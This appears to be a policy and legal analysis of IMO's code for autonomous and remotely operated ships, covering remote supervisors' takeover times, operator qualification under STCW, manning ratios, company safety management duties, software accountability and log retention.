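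Software that keeps the lookout by itself is harder to fit into rule 5, since nobody is watching or listening until an alert sounds. Its defenders can argue that a system serves the rule's purpose if it detects more than a tired officer would, because it provides a fuller appraisal. A court might accept this argument for a system with a strong record. But an appraisal also requires understanding what a detected object means, because the right action may depend on it.

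Conventional collision-avoidance software calculates positions, speeds and distances, so it may treat a burning boat like any other boat, or miss the meaning of a flag showing that a diver is in the water. These examples come from *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of vision-language models, AI models that interpret images and text, on 40 harbour scenes. The models either chose one cautious manoeuvre from a set of paths already checked to lie in open water or held the vessel's position. Models that answered in under ten seconds understood the scenes almost as well as slower ones, and the system kept a greater distance from fires than methods based on geometry alone.

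This is useful evidence that software can recognise some of the special circumstances covered by rule 2. It is weaker evidence for rule 5, because the system uses cameras and cannot hear. Christensen and colleagues designed it for the short period before a person takes over, and the operator can override it throughout. For now, the safest legal position is probably to combine cameras, microphones and radar with a person who monitors them attentively.

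Rule 2 also lists the people it does not excuse: the owner, the master and the crew. The list includes a master ashore only if the law accepts a person ashore as a master. A remote operator who is not the master is on it only if "crew" includes someone in an office, and the Code defines "onboard crew" as only people physically on the ship.

### Three minutes to understand and act

Suppose two ships approach each other head-on at 15 knots each. They close at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. If the software alerts the supervisor when the ships are three miles apart, they will collide in six minutes unless one of them acts. If the supervised ship must start its turn at 1.5 miles to pass at a safe distance, the supervisor has three minutes to understand the situation and act.

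In that time the supervisor has to notice the alert, open the right ship's display, identify the other vessel, work out what it is doing, decide how to turn and send the command. The vessels get about 150 metres closer every ten seconds. The alert must therefore sound at a distance equal to the turning distance plus the closing speed multiplied by the time the supervisor needs. For a supervisor who needs three minutes, that is 1.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 3 miles, with no margin.

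Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 master mariners about occasions when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. The masters estimated that in an emergency they took 2.9 minutes on average to get there and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. In the example above, a master who took that long would be ready six seconds before the turn had to start. Nine masters said they needed five minutes, by which time the ships would be half a mile apart. The estimates had practically no correlation with the masters' experience.

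These figures come from memory and include the walk to the bridge, which a supervisor already at a desk does not have to make. But the masters also had an officer who had been watching the situation and could explain it to them, while the supervisor of a ship with no crew has only the alarms and displays. In the 37 most stressful cases, the masters rated the officer's handover as fully effective 27 times. They rated the bridge alarms as fully effective only 18 times and as ineffective 11 times.

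Car takeover times are a poor basis for deciding how much warning a ship's supervisor needs, because car drivers take over far faster. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of driving studies, gives a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A driver is already at the scene and often needs only to brake or steer. For highly automated inland vessels, Christensen and colleagues cite experimental results that suggest takeover requires more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

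Suppose two supervised ships, A and B, raise the same alert at the same moment. Each is three miles from a different vessel, closing at 30 knots, and must turn before that distance falls to 1.5 miles. The supervisor deals with A first.

| Time needed per ship | Distance when A turns | Distance when B turns | Alert distance B would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | 2.25 miles | 1.5 miles, just in time | 3 miles |
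| 2 minutes | 2 miles | 1 mile, too late | 3.5 miles |
| 3 minutes | 1.5 miles, just in time | 0 miles, collision | 4.5 miles |

A supervisor who could handle either ship alone with a minute to spare is too late for the second when handling both. The table also understates the time needed, because it leaves out the time to decide which ship is in greater danger and to monitor A after it starts to turn. COLREG rule 8 requires careful checks on the effect of an avoiding action until the other vessel is past and clear.

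Handing B to a colleague solves the problem only if the colleague can understand B's situation within the same three minutes. Longer-range alerts help more, but they also produce more alerts about ships that would have passed safely. The software could instead start the turn itself and leave the supervisor to check it. The ship's safety would then depend on the software during the period when the Code expects a person to be ready. IMO recognises part of the difficulty, noting that a State that has approved a ROC for one MASS may need to review the assumptions behind that approval if the company adds a second.

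### What happened when people tried it

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) describes the most informative experiment on supervising several ships at once. The experiment, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, tested 32 people, some navigators and some gamers. It varied the number of vessels (one or three), the time available in the critical situation (20 or 60 seconds), the period of passive monitoring beforehand (5 or 30 minutes), and whether participants had a decision support system. Each participant handled one intervention in which the automation detected the problem and handed over control, and another in which the participant had to notice the problem.

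Participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. This does not show that seafaring experience is unnecessary, because the task was short and involved a joystick, and a master does much more than steer around a boat.

Cheng and colleagues analysed collision data from what appears to be the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The simulated ferry was 8.4 metres long and crossed a canal in Trondheim at 3 knots. Half of the participants were licensed navigators. A takeover counted as timely if the participant took control before the collision.

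| Time available | Ferries supervised | Advance warning | Timely takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One | Yes | 100% |
| 20 seconds | One | No | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three | Yes | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three | No | 0% |
| 60 seconds | One or three | With or without | 100% |

Nobody supervising three ferries took over in time when they had 20 seconds and no warning, but everybody who had 60 seconds did, including those with three ferries. Each percentage rests on only a few trials, and the participants with three ferries also faced heavier traffic, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra ferries from that of the traffic. Still, the pattern suggests that more warning time can make up for a good deal of extra work, which is a strong reason to take "ample time" seriously.

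Participants who took over in time did not always do so safely. Cheng and colleagues also measured the distance to the other two boats at takeover, and classed the takeover as adequate only if both were beyond a minimum safe distance. In their statistical model, the probability of an adequate takeover was about 69% with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds. In three sessions, the collision happened after the participant had taken control. A company that reports only how quickly its operators press the takeover button will therefore overstate how safe they are.

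*Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) used two simulator exercises and also found that workload was higher with three ships than with one. Display design affected how well navigators understood the situation, and novices found some designs particularly difficult. This makes it harder to set a general limit on the number of ships per person, because three ships on a good display might be easier to supervise than two on a bad one.

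### Boredom and misplaced trust

People become less attentive when they spend a long time watching for something that rarely happens, which psychologists call loss of vigilance. Cheng and colleagues chose their monitoring periods using psychological research indicating that people tend to stay alert for five minutes but probably lose vigilance after 20 to 30.

Veitch and colleagues reported that monitoring time affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Longer monitoring did not significantly delay takeovers. It was associated with differences in how well participants steered afterwards, but the share who kept a safe distance from both boats was, if anything, higher after 30 minutes of monitoring than after five. These results are only weakly reassuring, because half an hour in a laboratory is much shorter than a normal watch at sea, and people who volunteer for an experiment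 expect something to happen.

Even an operator who is wide awake can have automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. The operator may follow bad advice, such as the software's label of "buoy" for an object that looks like a small boat on camera, or may do nothing because no alert has sounded. People who approve the actions of AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, can have the same bias.

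The participants who supervised three ferries without a warning may have been waiting for one, or they may have had too much to watch. The results fit either explanation, but the remedies differ. If operators are overloaded, a better warning system helps. If they have learned to wait for warnings, a better system may improve their response most of the time but worsen it when the system fails.

Under paragraph 14.3 of the Code, watchkeeping duties should be designed to maintain "operational attentiveness", but IMO does not specify how. Cheng and colleagues suggest giving operators appropriate activities to keep them attentive. Supervising a second ship may do this during quiet hours, as a company might argue, but the operator would still have that ship to supervise when the first one raises an alarm. Short tasks connected with the same ship, such as regularly checking the radar against the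 camera picture, would be better. They keep the operator busy and also test whether the software is right.

### From the simulator to the sea

Researchers can use a simulator to stage collisions safely and repeat them under controlled conditions, but it reproduces poorly a job in which nothing goes wrong for months. Participants also know that their mistakes will not kill anyone. The Trondheim results come from a small, slow ferry that could stop within a canal. A loaded cargo ship responds much more slowly, so its supervisor has to plan much further ahead. Studies are also hard to compare. *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) argues for standardised procedures to compare the situational awareness of remote operators with that of navigators on site.

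Trials on real vessels have so far mainly shown that the equipment works. Christensen and colleagues tested their complete sequence in a harbour, where the system raised an alert, the vessel carried out a cautious manoeuvre, and an operator ashore took over with a joystick. The trial used one vessel, and the researchers know of no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several in realistic conditions.

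Schipper and Hijdra observed handovers between a ship and a control centre in the port of Rotterdam, including an emergency return of control to the wheelhouse. They also analysed data from a 96-metre cargo vessel on the Rhine between September 2024 and March 2025. The data covered 14 handovers and about seven hours of remote control in five months. The supplier's procedure was to idle the engines and centre the rudder at the moment of transfer. This is a sensible precaution, but an operator may not have time for it in an emergency. Schipper and Hijdra did not estimate how often handovers fail because the data set was far too small.

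The three-ship trial at Horten provides more experience of supervising several vessels, but it concerned engineering, and the crews still on board could explain a strange noise or walk over to a pump. Results from crewed ships are therefore weak evidence of how the same supervisor would manage ships with no one on board.

The best time to collect the missing evidence is before companies remove those crews. A flag State could require unannounced drills in which the software raises an alert on one ship, then on two, while a qualified person on each bridge stands ready to step in. With a common format for reporting the ships' log data, States could compare how long supervisors took to start an effective manoeuvre, including supervisors at the end of a quiet night watch.

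## Setting qualifications and staffing

An alert that leaves three minutes to act is useful only if the person who receives it is competent and not busy with another ship. Before a ROC opens, the flag State therefore has to decide what remote operators must know and how many must be on duty. For conventional ships, STCW and IMO's principles of safe manning cover these matters. The MASS Code relies heavily on both, although governments wrote them for people who work on board.

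### How STCW certifies seafarers

Under article VI of IMO's *International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers, 1978* (1978), States issue certificates to masters, officers and ratings who meet requirements for service, age, medical fitness, training, qualification and examinations. A certificate of competency entitles an officer to serve in a given capacity, such as chief mate. IMO distinguishes it from a certificate of proficiency, which confirms only that a seafarer has met particular requirements for training, competence or sea service.

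The detailed standards are in the STCW Code, which governments added in 1995. IMO's *Adoption of the Seafarers' Training, Certification and Watchkeeping Code* groups the work by function, such as navigation or marine engineering, and by level of responsibility. Masters and chief mates work at management level, watchkeeping officers at operational level and ratings at support level. Tables list the knowledge each competence requires, how a candidate may demonstrate it and the criteria for judging it.

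Certification also requires time at sea. A deck officer on the usual training route needs 12 months of sea service for a first certificate. To command a ship of 3,000 gross tonnage or more, the officer needs another 36 months in charge of navigational watches, or 24 if the officer spent at least 12 of them as chief mate. Masters and officers must show every five years that they are still competent, usually through recent sea service.

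Whether any of this applies to someone ashore is disputed because article III limits the Convention to seafarers "serving on board" seagoing ships. The STCW Code likewise defines competence through "functions on board ship". An operator who steers a ship from an office in Horten performs one of those functions, but not on board. The argument for including such operators is that a badly trained navigator endangers other ships as much from a desk as from a bridge. That is a good reason to amend the treaty, but a weak one for ignoring the words "on board" in the clause that defines its scope. UNCLOS is easier to extend to operators ashore because it does not specify where a master must be.

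### A floor and an option

The MASS Code deals with this gap in four paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Who it concerns | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 14.1.2 | Flag State | May consider STCW's training and watchkeeping standards for roles in a ROC |
| 14.1.3 | Flag State | May treat a ROC as directly associated with the bridge, or as part of the machinery space, so that STCW's watchkeeping rules may also apply there |
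| 14.2.2 | Remote operators who count towards safe manning | Should be qualified and competent to a level not below STCW's |
| 14.4.2 | Remote operators at any level of responsibility | Should be qualified to at least STCW's level and have completed additional training |

The table shows STCW as optional in the first row and as a minimum in the last two. These provisions are consistent if STCW sets the minimum level of competence but each State can choose how to secure it. A State could then require ordinary STCW certificates or create another qualification that is at least as demanding.

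The wording leaves open whether a qualification without sea time can be "not less than" STCW's. A company might argue that sea service is only a way to become competent, and that a long simulator course could do the same. A seafarers' union could answer that STCW makes sea service a condition of the certificate, so anyone without it falls below the minimum. The text better supports the union, because paragraph 14.5.1 allows remote experience to count towards the revalidation of certificates, which implies that people in a ROC already hold them. But the MASS Code is voluntary, so a State that preferred the company's reading would not legally breach it.

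### Can a control room be part of the bridge?

Paragraph 14.1.3 addresses the harder problem of an empty bridge. STCW's watchkeeping rules require the officer in charge of a navigational watch to stay on the bridge or in a place "directly associated" with it, such as the chartroom. A ship with nobody on the bridge has no officer who meets this requirement unless the ROC counts as a directly associated location.

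One delegation objected to this step at the May 2026 session of the Maritime Safety Committee. According to IMO, the delegation argued that the paragraphs linking remote operators to STCW should not change mandatory requirements such as those on bridge watchkeeping. It also said that States had too little experience of how ROCs perform to decide whether an ROC could count as part of the bridge, and wanted to leave that question to the experience-building phase. The working group still reaffirmed both 14.1.2 and 14.1.3.

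The objection is persuasive. An officer in a chartroom can walk a few steps back to the bridge and look out of the window, whereas a control room in another country is connected to the ship only by a data link. A voluntary code also cannot change what the treaty means, so a port State could reject a flag State's interpretation. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* describes the decision on STCW standards as one "for the present".

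Waiting has a drawback, however, because States can gain experience of empty bridges only by allowing some. STCW regulation I/13, which governs trials, could help. DNV's *IMO Sub-committee on human element, training and watchkeeping (HTW11)* reports that IMO's training sub-committee agreed in 2025 to apply this regulation to trials of MASS. A cautious flag State could first run a closely monitored trial for a limited period, then use paragraph 14.1.3 once it had results to show other States.

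### What remote operators should learn

Under the MASS Code, remote operators should hold a seafarer's certificate, train in remote operations, and have their knowledge, proficiency and experience evaluated. They should understand the systems in the ROC and on the ship well enough to operate them safely. When they join a particular ship, they should learn its equipment, procedures and characteristics, including those that matter in an emergency. The ship's drills should include the ROC, and if there are people on board, the crew and the operators should practise emergencies and system failures together.

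Joint drills are probably the most valuable item on the list. If a fire breaks out with two technicians and a master on board, the operator ashore may have the best camera view while the master has the only working fire hose, so they need to have agreed beforehand who closes the ventilation. The Code also extends SOLAS's provisions on a common working language to the ROC, which matters because the people on board and the operators ashore may never have met.

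IMO gives no syllabus, course length or pass mark for remote operators. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) has supplied much of the missing detail for small vessels. Its *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* sets out competences in tables that follow STCW's format, with assessment through approved courses, simulators, practical training or examinations. At management level, MCA expects operators to coordinate cyber risk assessments and understand network segmentation, which few masters have needed to do on a conventional bridge. Segmentation means dividing a computer network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest.

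DNV published a competence standard for operators of remote control centres in 2021, with a recommended practice for certifying those operators. A certificate from a classification society such as DNV can show that a person has met a standard, but it gives no right to serve on a ship unless the flag State accepts it. Two Russian maritime universities run training programmes for MASS, according to IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). Without an agreed international syllabus, a ROC that serves ships from several countries may have to meet a different standard for each country.

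### Three steps, and a treaty under review

The Maritime Safety Committee agreed in May 2026 to develop the training rules in three steps. The high-level provisions in the voluntary Code came first. Guidance will follow during the experience-building phase, and mandatory standards will come later in "an appropriate IMO instrument". The Committee did not name the instrument, which could be STCW, the mandatory MASS Code or both.

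STCW is undergoing its third major revision, after those of 1995 and 2010. According to IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code*, the first phase ended in February 2025 with a list of more than 400 gaps. IMO began the second phase, drafting amendments, in February 2026 with the chapters on deck and engine officers, and a working group continued it in March. IMO has not yet scheduled work on several other chapters. It expects the Committee to consider approving the revised treaty in 2029 or 2030, but has not set a date for adoption.

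In theory this fits the plan to adopt the mandatory MASS Code by July 2030, but the standards for remote operators depend on guidance that nobody has written, and that guidance depends on data that States have no agreed way to report. If the standards are not included in the current revision of STCW, IMO could still amend the treaty separately or put the standards in the MASS Code. The second option would be quicker, but officers on board and operators ashore could then be subject to different rules even though they keep the same watch.

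### How many people, for how many ships

A minimum safe manning document lists the minimum number of crew a ship needs to sail and the qualifications they must hold. Under section 5.9 of the MASS Code, the ship should have such a document and the ROC should have another for operating that ship. The documents should specify whether someone on board or a remote operator fills each post. They should account for normal operation, fallback states, emergencies and fatigue.

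A ROC that runs several ships should have one manning document per ship and a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks. Every flag State that has issued one of the documents should approve the plan. A ROC that supervises ships under the flags of Norway, Australia and Japan therefore needs three approvals for one plan, and the strictest of the three States may in effect decide how the whole ROC works.

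IMO does not specify whether one operator may fill a post in several ships' documents at the same time. The idea of a master plan suggests that it expected some sharing, since a room where every ship had its own staff would hardly need one. But the Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator, and the choice greatly affects costs. Suppose a ROC supervises four ships around the clock, and each ship's document requires one navigator on watch. Keeping one post filled for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before leave and sickness. On that basis, the ROC needs about 17 navigators if each ship must have its own on watch, compared with about four if one can cover all four ships.

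| Ships per navigator | Navigators on each watch | Navigators employed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One | Four | 17 |
| Two | Two | 9 |
| Four | One | 5 |

The company in this example saves 12 salaries by assigning one navigator to all four ships, but this leaves nobody to watch the other three when one has an emergency. A manning document that allows for emergencies should therefore base staffing on the busiest moment that could credibly occur and include a second navigator who already knows the ships.

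STCW's limits on working hours offer remote supervisors little protection. IMO's *Standards regarding watchkeeping* sets a minimum of 10 hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 in any seven days. Two navigators could cover a post around the clock in 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, and still meet both requirements. Such hours are hard even on a ship, where an officer can walk about the bridge, and seem harder for someone watching screens. MCA's *MGN 703*, which covers remotely operated workboats, supplements the seafaring rules with British guidance on managing fatigue ashore.

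A company may open a ROC with one ship and add others later. Under paragraph 6.4.2, if a change alters the ship's Concept of Operations, the company should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment, and the flag State may decide how much work this involves. When a second ship joins the ROC, however, a review of the original approval only "may be necessary". This review should be automatic, because the first ship's manning document is based on the workload of one ship, and an operator who was alert and unhurried with one ship may be less alert and more hurried with two.

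A flag State could limit the number of ships per navigator through the existing certification documents. The record attached to a ROC's certificate has a section for operational limitations, including those connected with the human element and the number of control stations. The approval documents should also make it possible to evaluate each operator's expected workload. For example, the flag State could allow three ships per navigator in open water but only one in a port approach, and state how quickly a second navigator must be available. This would fit the evidence better than a fixed ratio, because warning time and display design mattered in the simulator experiments as well as the number of ships.

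### Experienced seafarers or a new profession

The argument for employing only experienced seafarers is that time at sea develops judgement. Someone who has worked on a ship's bridge in a gale knows how a loaded ship behaves when it turns across the waves, and may be able to tell from a fishing boat's movements that it is about to haul in its nets. An experienced seafarer is also more likely to notice when the software's plan is legal but foolish. When IMO's training sub-committee discussed simulators in February 2026, some delegations stressed the unique value of learning at sea for developing professional judgement and leadership.

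Those who see remote supervision as a new profession point out that much of the job has no equivalent on a ship. The operator has to follow several vessels through screens, recognise when a sensor is giving the software false readings, and deal with a failing data link or a cyberattack. Navigators do not learn this from years on a bridge, and may pick up habits there that depend on feeling the ship move. The Trondheim simulator experiment, in which navigators did no better overall than gamers, gives this view limited support.

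The two arguments concern different parts of the work, so a sensible rule would require both kinds of skill. MCA's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025) takes this approach in a pilot scheme for uncrewed vessels under 24 metres and 500 gross tonnage. Candidates must already hold a suitable seafaring certificate for merchant ships, workboats or fishing vessels. After a course, they receive a certificate of proficiency and may keep a navigational watch from a ROC. To reach management level, they complete a training record book on the job, obtain testimonials from a master and the company, and take a second course. They also need training specific to their company, ROC and vessel.

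The scheme's requirements for maintaining skills are less demanding. An operator needs 400 hours of remote service over at least 50 days in five years, plus a refresher course. That averages ten eight-hour days a year, which seems low for someone who may have to take over a ship within minutes. People who have left the industry have a lighter route, but it requires 300 hours in the previous five years, so it excludes anyone who has been away that whole time.

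Requiring a seafaring certificate is the safer choice for now, because experienced officers are available and nobody has shown that people without sea time can do the whole job. But the requirement should not become permanent by default. States could record operators' sea experience alongside their drill results to find out which tasks it helps them do better.

### When nobody goes to sea

If a rule relies on seafarers, there must be ships to train them on. If uncrewed ships became common, there would be fewer places for cadets, and eventually fewer officers with the experience a ROC needs. Uncrewed ships cannot easily take trainees. Under the MASS Code's presence rule, a master should be on board whenever anyone else is, so a company that had moved the master's post ashore would need to put a master back on board to take even one cadet.

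Simulators could fill part of the gap, but governments disagree about how much. The United States, Japan, Israel and a group including Brazil proposed letting simulator training replace some of the sea service required for an officer's first certificate. Supporters said trainees can experience more types of ship and more emergencies in a simulator than on a few voyages. India called the change premature without robust evidence. The Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* (2026) reports a provisional outcome in March, supported by more than 37 flag States, under which simulator training could replace up to three months of sea service. A deck cadet usually needs 12 months, so at least nine would still have to be served on a ship.

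Revalidation may hide the problem for years, because both the MASS Code and the MCA scheme count remote service towards keeping a seafarer's certificate valid. This is fair to officers who move ashore, who would otherwise have to go back to sea or lose their qualification. But a master who joined a ROC at 35 could still hold a valid certificate at 60, with no time at sea in the previous 25 years.

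The effects would also be uneven. At the May 2026 session, the Cook Islands asked how IMO would ensure a just transition to other work for the many seafarers affected, particularly those from developing countries. Some could become remote operators, but only if their training colleges can afford the simulators and either ROCs open where they live or employers bring them to the ROCs.

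## Putting duties on the companies behind the supervisor

A navigator who supervises four ships at once probably did not choose that number. The company decides how many navigators to hire, which data link to buy and when to install new software. If the State withdraws the navigator's certificate after a collision, the replacement will still have to supervise four ships at once. The law therefore needs to put duties on the organisations that make these decisions as well.

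IMO's *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* already puts duties on the companies that operate conventional ships. It grew out of accident investigations in the 1980s that found major errors by management. Like the MASS Code, it uses the word "should", but SOLAS made it mandatory in 1998.

### What a Company already has to do

The ISM Code places its duties on a "Company". This is either the shipowner or another organisation, such as a manager, that has taken over responsibility for operating the ship and agreed to accept all the Code's duties. If the Company is not the owner, the owner must report its name to the flag State.

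The Company runs a documented safety management system. The Company also defines in writing the responsibility and authority of everyone whose work affects safety, gives the master the necessary support, and investigates accidents and hazardous situations. It appoints a "designated person" ashore with direct access to the highest level of management, so a master's warning about tired crews can bypass a middle manager who wants to save money.

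A Company that meets these requirements receives a Document of Compliance for up to five years, subject to annual checks. If there is evidence of a major failure, the flag State should withdraw it, along with the safety management certificates of all associated ships. This risk gives senior managers a stronger reason to act than the threat of one operator losing a certificate.

### Extending the system to the control room

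Under section 5.7 of the MASS Code, the Company should apply its safety management system at any ROC involved in operating the ship. It should document how it divides tasks between itself, the ROC and the ship. The flag State should include the ROC when it checks the Company. IMO also expects the safety management system to take account of "emotional pressure" and stress on the people involved. A Company could hardly do this without considering how many ships each person supervises.

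Each remote operations centre (ROC) should hold a separate certificate for every ship it operates. Surveyors test the ROC with that ship before issuing the certificate and return for periodic checks. A record attached to the certificate lists the ROC's operational restrictions and the performance of its data link.

These certificates show that a ROC can operate each ship, but not that it can operate all of them at the same time. IACS, the association of classification societies, pointed out in its *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026) that one workstation might connect to several ships, and asked for a certificate that allowed for this. It also asked IMO to clarify "remote operation capacity", a term in the draft certificate. The adopted form has space for only one ship and does not mention capacity.

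The rules on withdrawing certificates are another weak point. A flag State that withdraws a ROC's certificate for one ship should review the other certificates it has issued to that ROC, but the Code has no provision for warning other flag States. Norway could find that a ROC's backup power had failed while Australia continued to rely on the same power supply.

A separate company may run the ROC, as Massterly does in Horten. Section 11.3 lets such a "remote operation management" company, with the flag State's approval, set up its own certified safety management system. That system supplements the Company's system.

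| Document | Holder | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Document of Compliance | The Company | Its safety management |
| Safety Management Certificate | The ship | How the Company and the ship's managers apply that system |
| MASS Safety Certificate | The ship | Its autonomous and remotely operated functions |
| MASS ROC Certificate | The ROC, one for each ship | Its ability to operate that ship |
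| Document of Compliance for remote operation management | The company running the ROC | Its own safety management |
| ROC Management Certificate | Each ROC run by that company | How the ROC applies the company's system |

A company with two ROCs that can each operate the same six ships needs 12 MASS ROC Certificates, two ROC Management Certificates and one Document of Compliance. None of these 15 documents necessarily shows how the two companies' systems fit together. According to section 11.3, the MASS ROC Certificate should clearly establish that relationship, but the model form has no space for it. A flag State could add one, since the forms are only guidance.

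Certification of this kind began before the Code. MarineLink's *DNV Clears Ocean Infinity’s Remotely Supported Vessel Operations* (2024) reports that DNV gave Ocean Infinity, a survey company, a statement of compliance in September 2024, which allowed it to start moving ship-related tasks ashore.

### From a concept to a certificate

Before a ship receives its certificate, the applicant has to convince the flag State that the ship will be as safe as a conventional one. This would apply to a company that wants software to avoid collisions at night while a remote operator supervises. The process has five steps, which may overlap.

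1. **Preliminary design.** The company submits its Concept of Operations, a first risk assessment and an "approval basis", which sets out what the ship will have to demonstrate.
2. **Preliminary approval.** A fuller risk assessment might show that the software misses small wooden boats in heavy rain. The company could add a thermal camera or exclude heavy rain from the operational envelope. It also submits a plan for testing the ship, including its response to faults and unexpected inputs.
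3. **Testing.** Simulations can come first but should not replace full-scale tests. A provisional certificate can let the ship start work within a set area and period.
4. **Final approval.** The company links the test results to the approval basis, declares that the ship complies, and proposes requirements for future surveys, training and maintenance.
5. **Operation.** The flag State may attach conditions to keep the ship as safe as its approved design, and the company revisits the risk assessment if the Concept of Operations changes.

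Remote operators should take part in realistic tests before certification. They may notice problems that engineers miss, such as an alarm that sounds the same as another ship's. Kongsberg Maritime expected a similar sequence for the move of the chief engineer's job to Horten, with full approval only after a period of testing overseen by DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority.

In the second step, the company submits a task allocation summary, which assigns each task to a person or to software. The flag State approves the summary and considers it when setting the minimum crew. In the example, the summary might assign routine course changes to the software and distress call responses to the remote operator.

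The summary need not identify the operator's employer. That information belongs in the Company's safety management documents, which divide tasks between the Company and the ROC. An investigator therefore needs the summary to establish that a person should have been watching the radar, and the Company's documents to establish which company should have provided that person. The applicant should align the summary with the other design documents, but the Code does not specifically call for comparing it with the safety management documents. A flag State should make that comparison before final approval.

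### Who answers for the software

Section 10.5 of the MASS Code extends accountability to "entities developing, deploying, or operating software". They should have mechanisms to ensure that their software works properly, and the software should be auditable and traceable to them. If a program mistakes a fishing boat for a wave, an investigator should be able to find out who wrote, installed and operated it.

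The section does not divide the work among these organisations. All three could have some form of audit without any of them testing the software on the particular ship. A flag State has less power over a developer than over a Company, because the Code provides no certificate for developers that the State could withdraw. However, the State can refuse to certify the ship until the Company produces the developer's test records, so the Company needs a contract that entitles it to those records.

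Software updates make tracing harder. Suppose a surveyor approves a ship with version 4.1 of its navigation software and the supplier installs version 4.2 a month later. The Code calls for an additional survey after major modifications, which may include updates that affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. It does not specify who decides whether an update is major. The supplier understands the change best but has a commercial interest in avoiding the delay a survey would cause.

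IACS proposed recording the certified software version and indicating which version changes would require a new check. The adopted records have no field for either. Without the version number, a port inspector cannot tell from the certificate whether the ship is running the software that the surveyor approved. A flag State could easily add the missing fields without waiting for the mandatory code.

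### Are 30 days of records enough?

Under section 9.10, a ship's logs should be detailed enough to restore a complete record of its operations, including remote operations and automated decisions. Companies should keep the data for at least 30 days and give it to the flag State and other marine investigation authorities on request. The ROC should have tamper-proof storage for the data it sends and receives.

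Such records may matter more than they do on a conventional ship. The law firm Hill Dickinson, in *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026), expects data and audit trails to overtake interviews with the master and crew as evidence. If no one was on board, there is no eyewitness account from the bridge.

Thirty days may be enough after a collision that everyone notices, if investigators ask for the data promptly. But section 9.10 does not expressly require the company to keep data beyond that period after an accident or a request. If a fisherman complains after six weeks that an uncrewed ship nearly hit him, the company may already have lawfully deleted the evidence.

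The period also fits poorly with the ISM Code, under which a Company audits itself at least once a year. An auditor who arrives in December may find detailed logs only from November. If operators ignored alarms all summer because there were too many, the auditor might never find out.

The main argument for a short period is the volume of data. Eight cameras on a ship, each producing 4 megabits per second, would generate about 346 gigabytes a day, or roughly 10 terabytes in 30 days. A text log of alerts, commands and software decisions might produce only one kilobyte per second, or about 32 gigabytes a year.

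A sensible rule would let companies delete routine video after 30 days but require them to keep the text log for at least 15 months, because the ISM Code allows a yearly audit to run up to three months late in exceptional circumstances. The log should include the software version, the location of control and the name of the master. After any accident, near miss or complaint, companies should stop deleting all related data, including video.

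Access to the logs is also limited. In their paper to IMO, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS suggested giving port and coastal States access as well, but the adopted text does not include this. A port inspector who is not investigating an accident therefore has no access under section 9.10. National law will determine whether investigators can obtain records held in a foreign ROC. Remote operators have no stated right to the logs either, although they may need them to show that an alarm never reached their screen.

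The same paper proposed deleting a draft provision on automatically recording when the navigation system entered a degraded or fallback state, because its sponsors thought the general logging rule covered this. They were probably right, since a record without these events would hardly be complete. Still, an explicit list of events would give companies less discretion over what to omit.

### Dividing the work by contract

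Certificates show which organisations a flag State has approved, but contracts determine much of what each organisation does. In October 2024, the shipping association BIMCO adopted AUTOSHIPMAN, a standard agreement between owners and outside managers of remotely controlled or fully autonomous ships (BIMCO, 2024). BIMCO's *AUTOSHIPMAN now available* (2024) explains that the agreement lets ships switch modes during a voyage, for example to meet legal requirements when they enter port.

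*AUTOSHIPMAN 2024 and Certification for Autonomous Vessels in the U.K* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes the agreement clause by clause. The manager acts as the owner's agent. The parties choose who runs the ROC and whether the manager, the owner or a third party provides it. "Crew" includes ROC operators as well as seafarers on board.

| Party | Typical work | Source of the obligation |
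|---|---|---|
| Owner | Appoints the manager and agrees who provides the ROC | AUTOSHIPMAN |
| Manager | Keeps the ship's equipment for remote or autonomous operation up to date | AUTOSHIPMAN |
| ROC company | Provides competent operators and maintains and insures the ROC | AUTOSHIPMAN if the manager runs the ROC; otherwise a separate contract |
| Software supplier | Corrects faults and supplies updates | A separate supply contract |

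The manager must use "best endeavours" and follow "sound ROC management practice". The agreement does not define that standard, and Haynes Boone expect its meaning to develop as the industry does. Until then, a court might use the MASS Code as evidence of sound practice, which would give the voluntary Code some legal effect between companies.

The AUTOSHIPMAN contract uses the four degrees of autonomy that the MASS Code has since dropped. One degree often cannot describe a whole ship, so the parties could disagree about which services they had agreed on. They could avoid this by attaching the task allocation summary to the contract and naming the company responsible for each task.

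### How a task can fall between two companies

Suppose company A operates a ship and pays company B to supervise it from a ROC. Both have certified safety management systems. A supplier updates the navigation software to reduce false alarms, and as a side effect the software now reports small boats at two miles instead of three. Company A installs the update on the ship. Company B's procedures and staffing are still based on a warning at three miles.

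One night the ship hits a fishing boat. Company A argues that supervision was B's job, and B argues that the ship's software was A's. Each may have followed its own procedures and passed its audit, but nobody checked whether the update left B's operators enough time to act. The MASS Code calls for a new evaluation of the Concept of Operations after a software change, but does not specify which company should do it.

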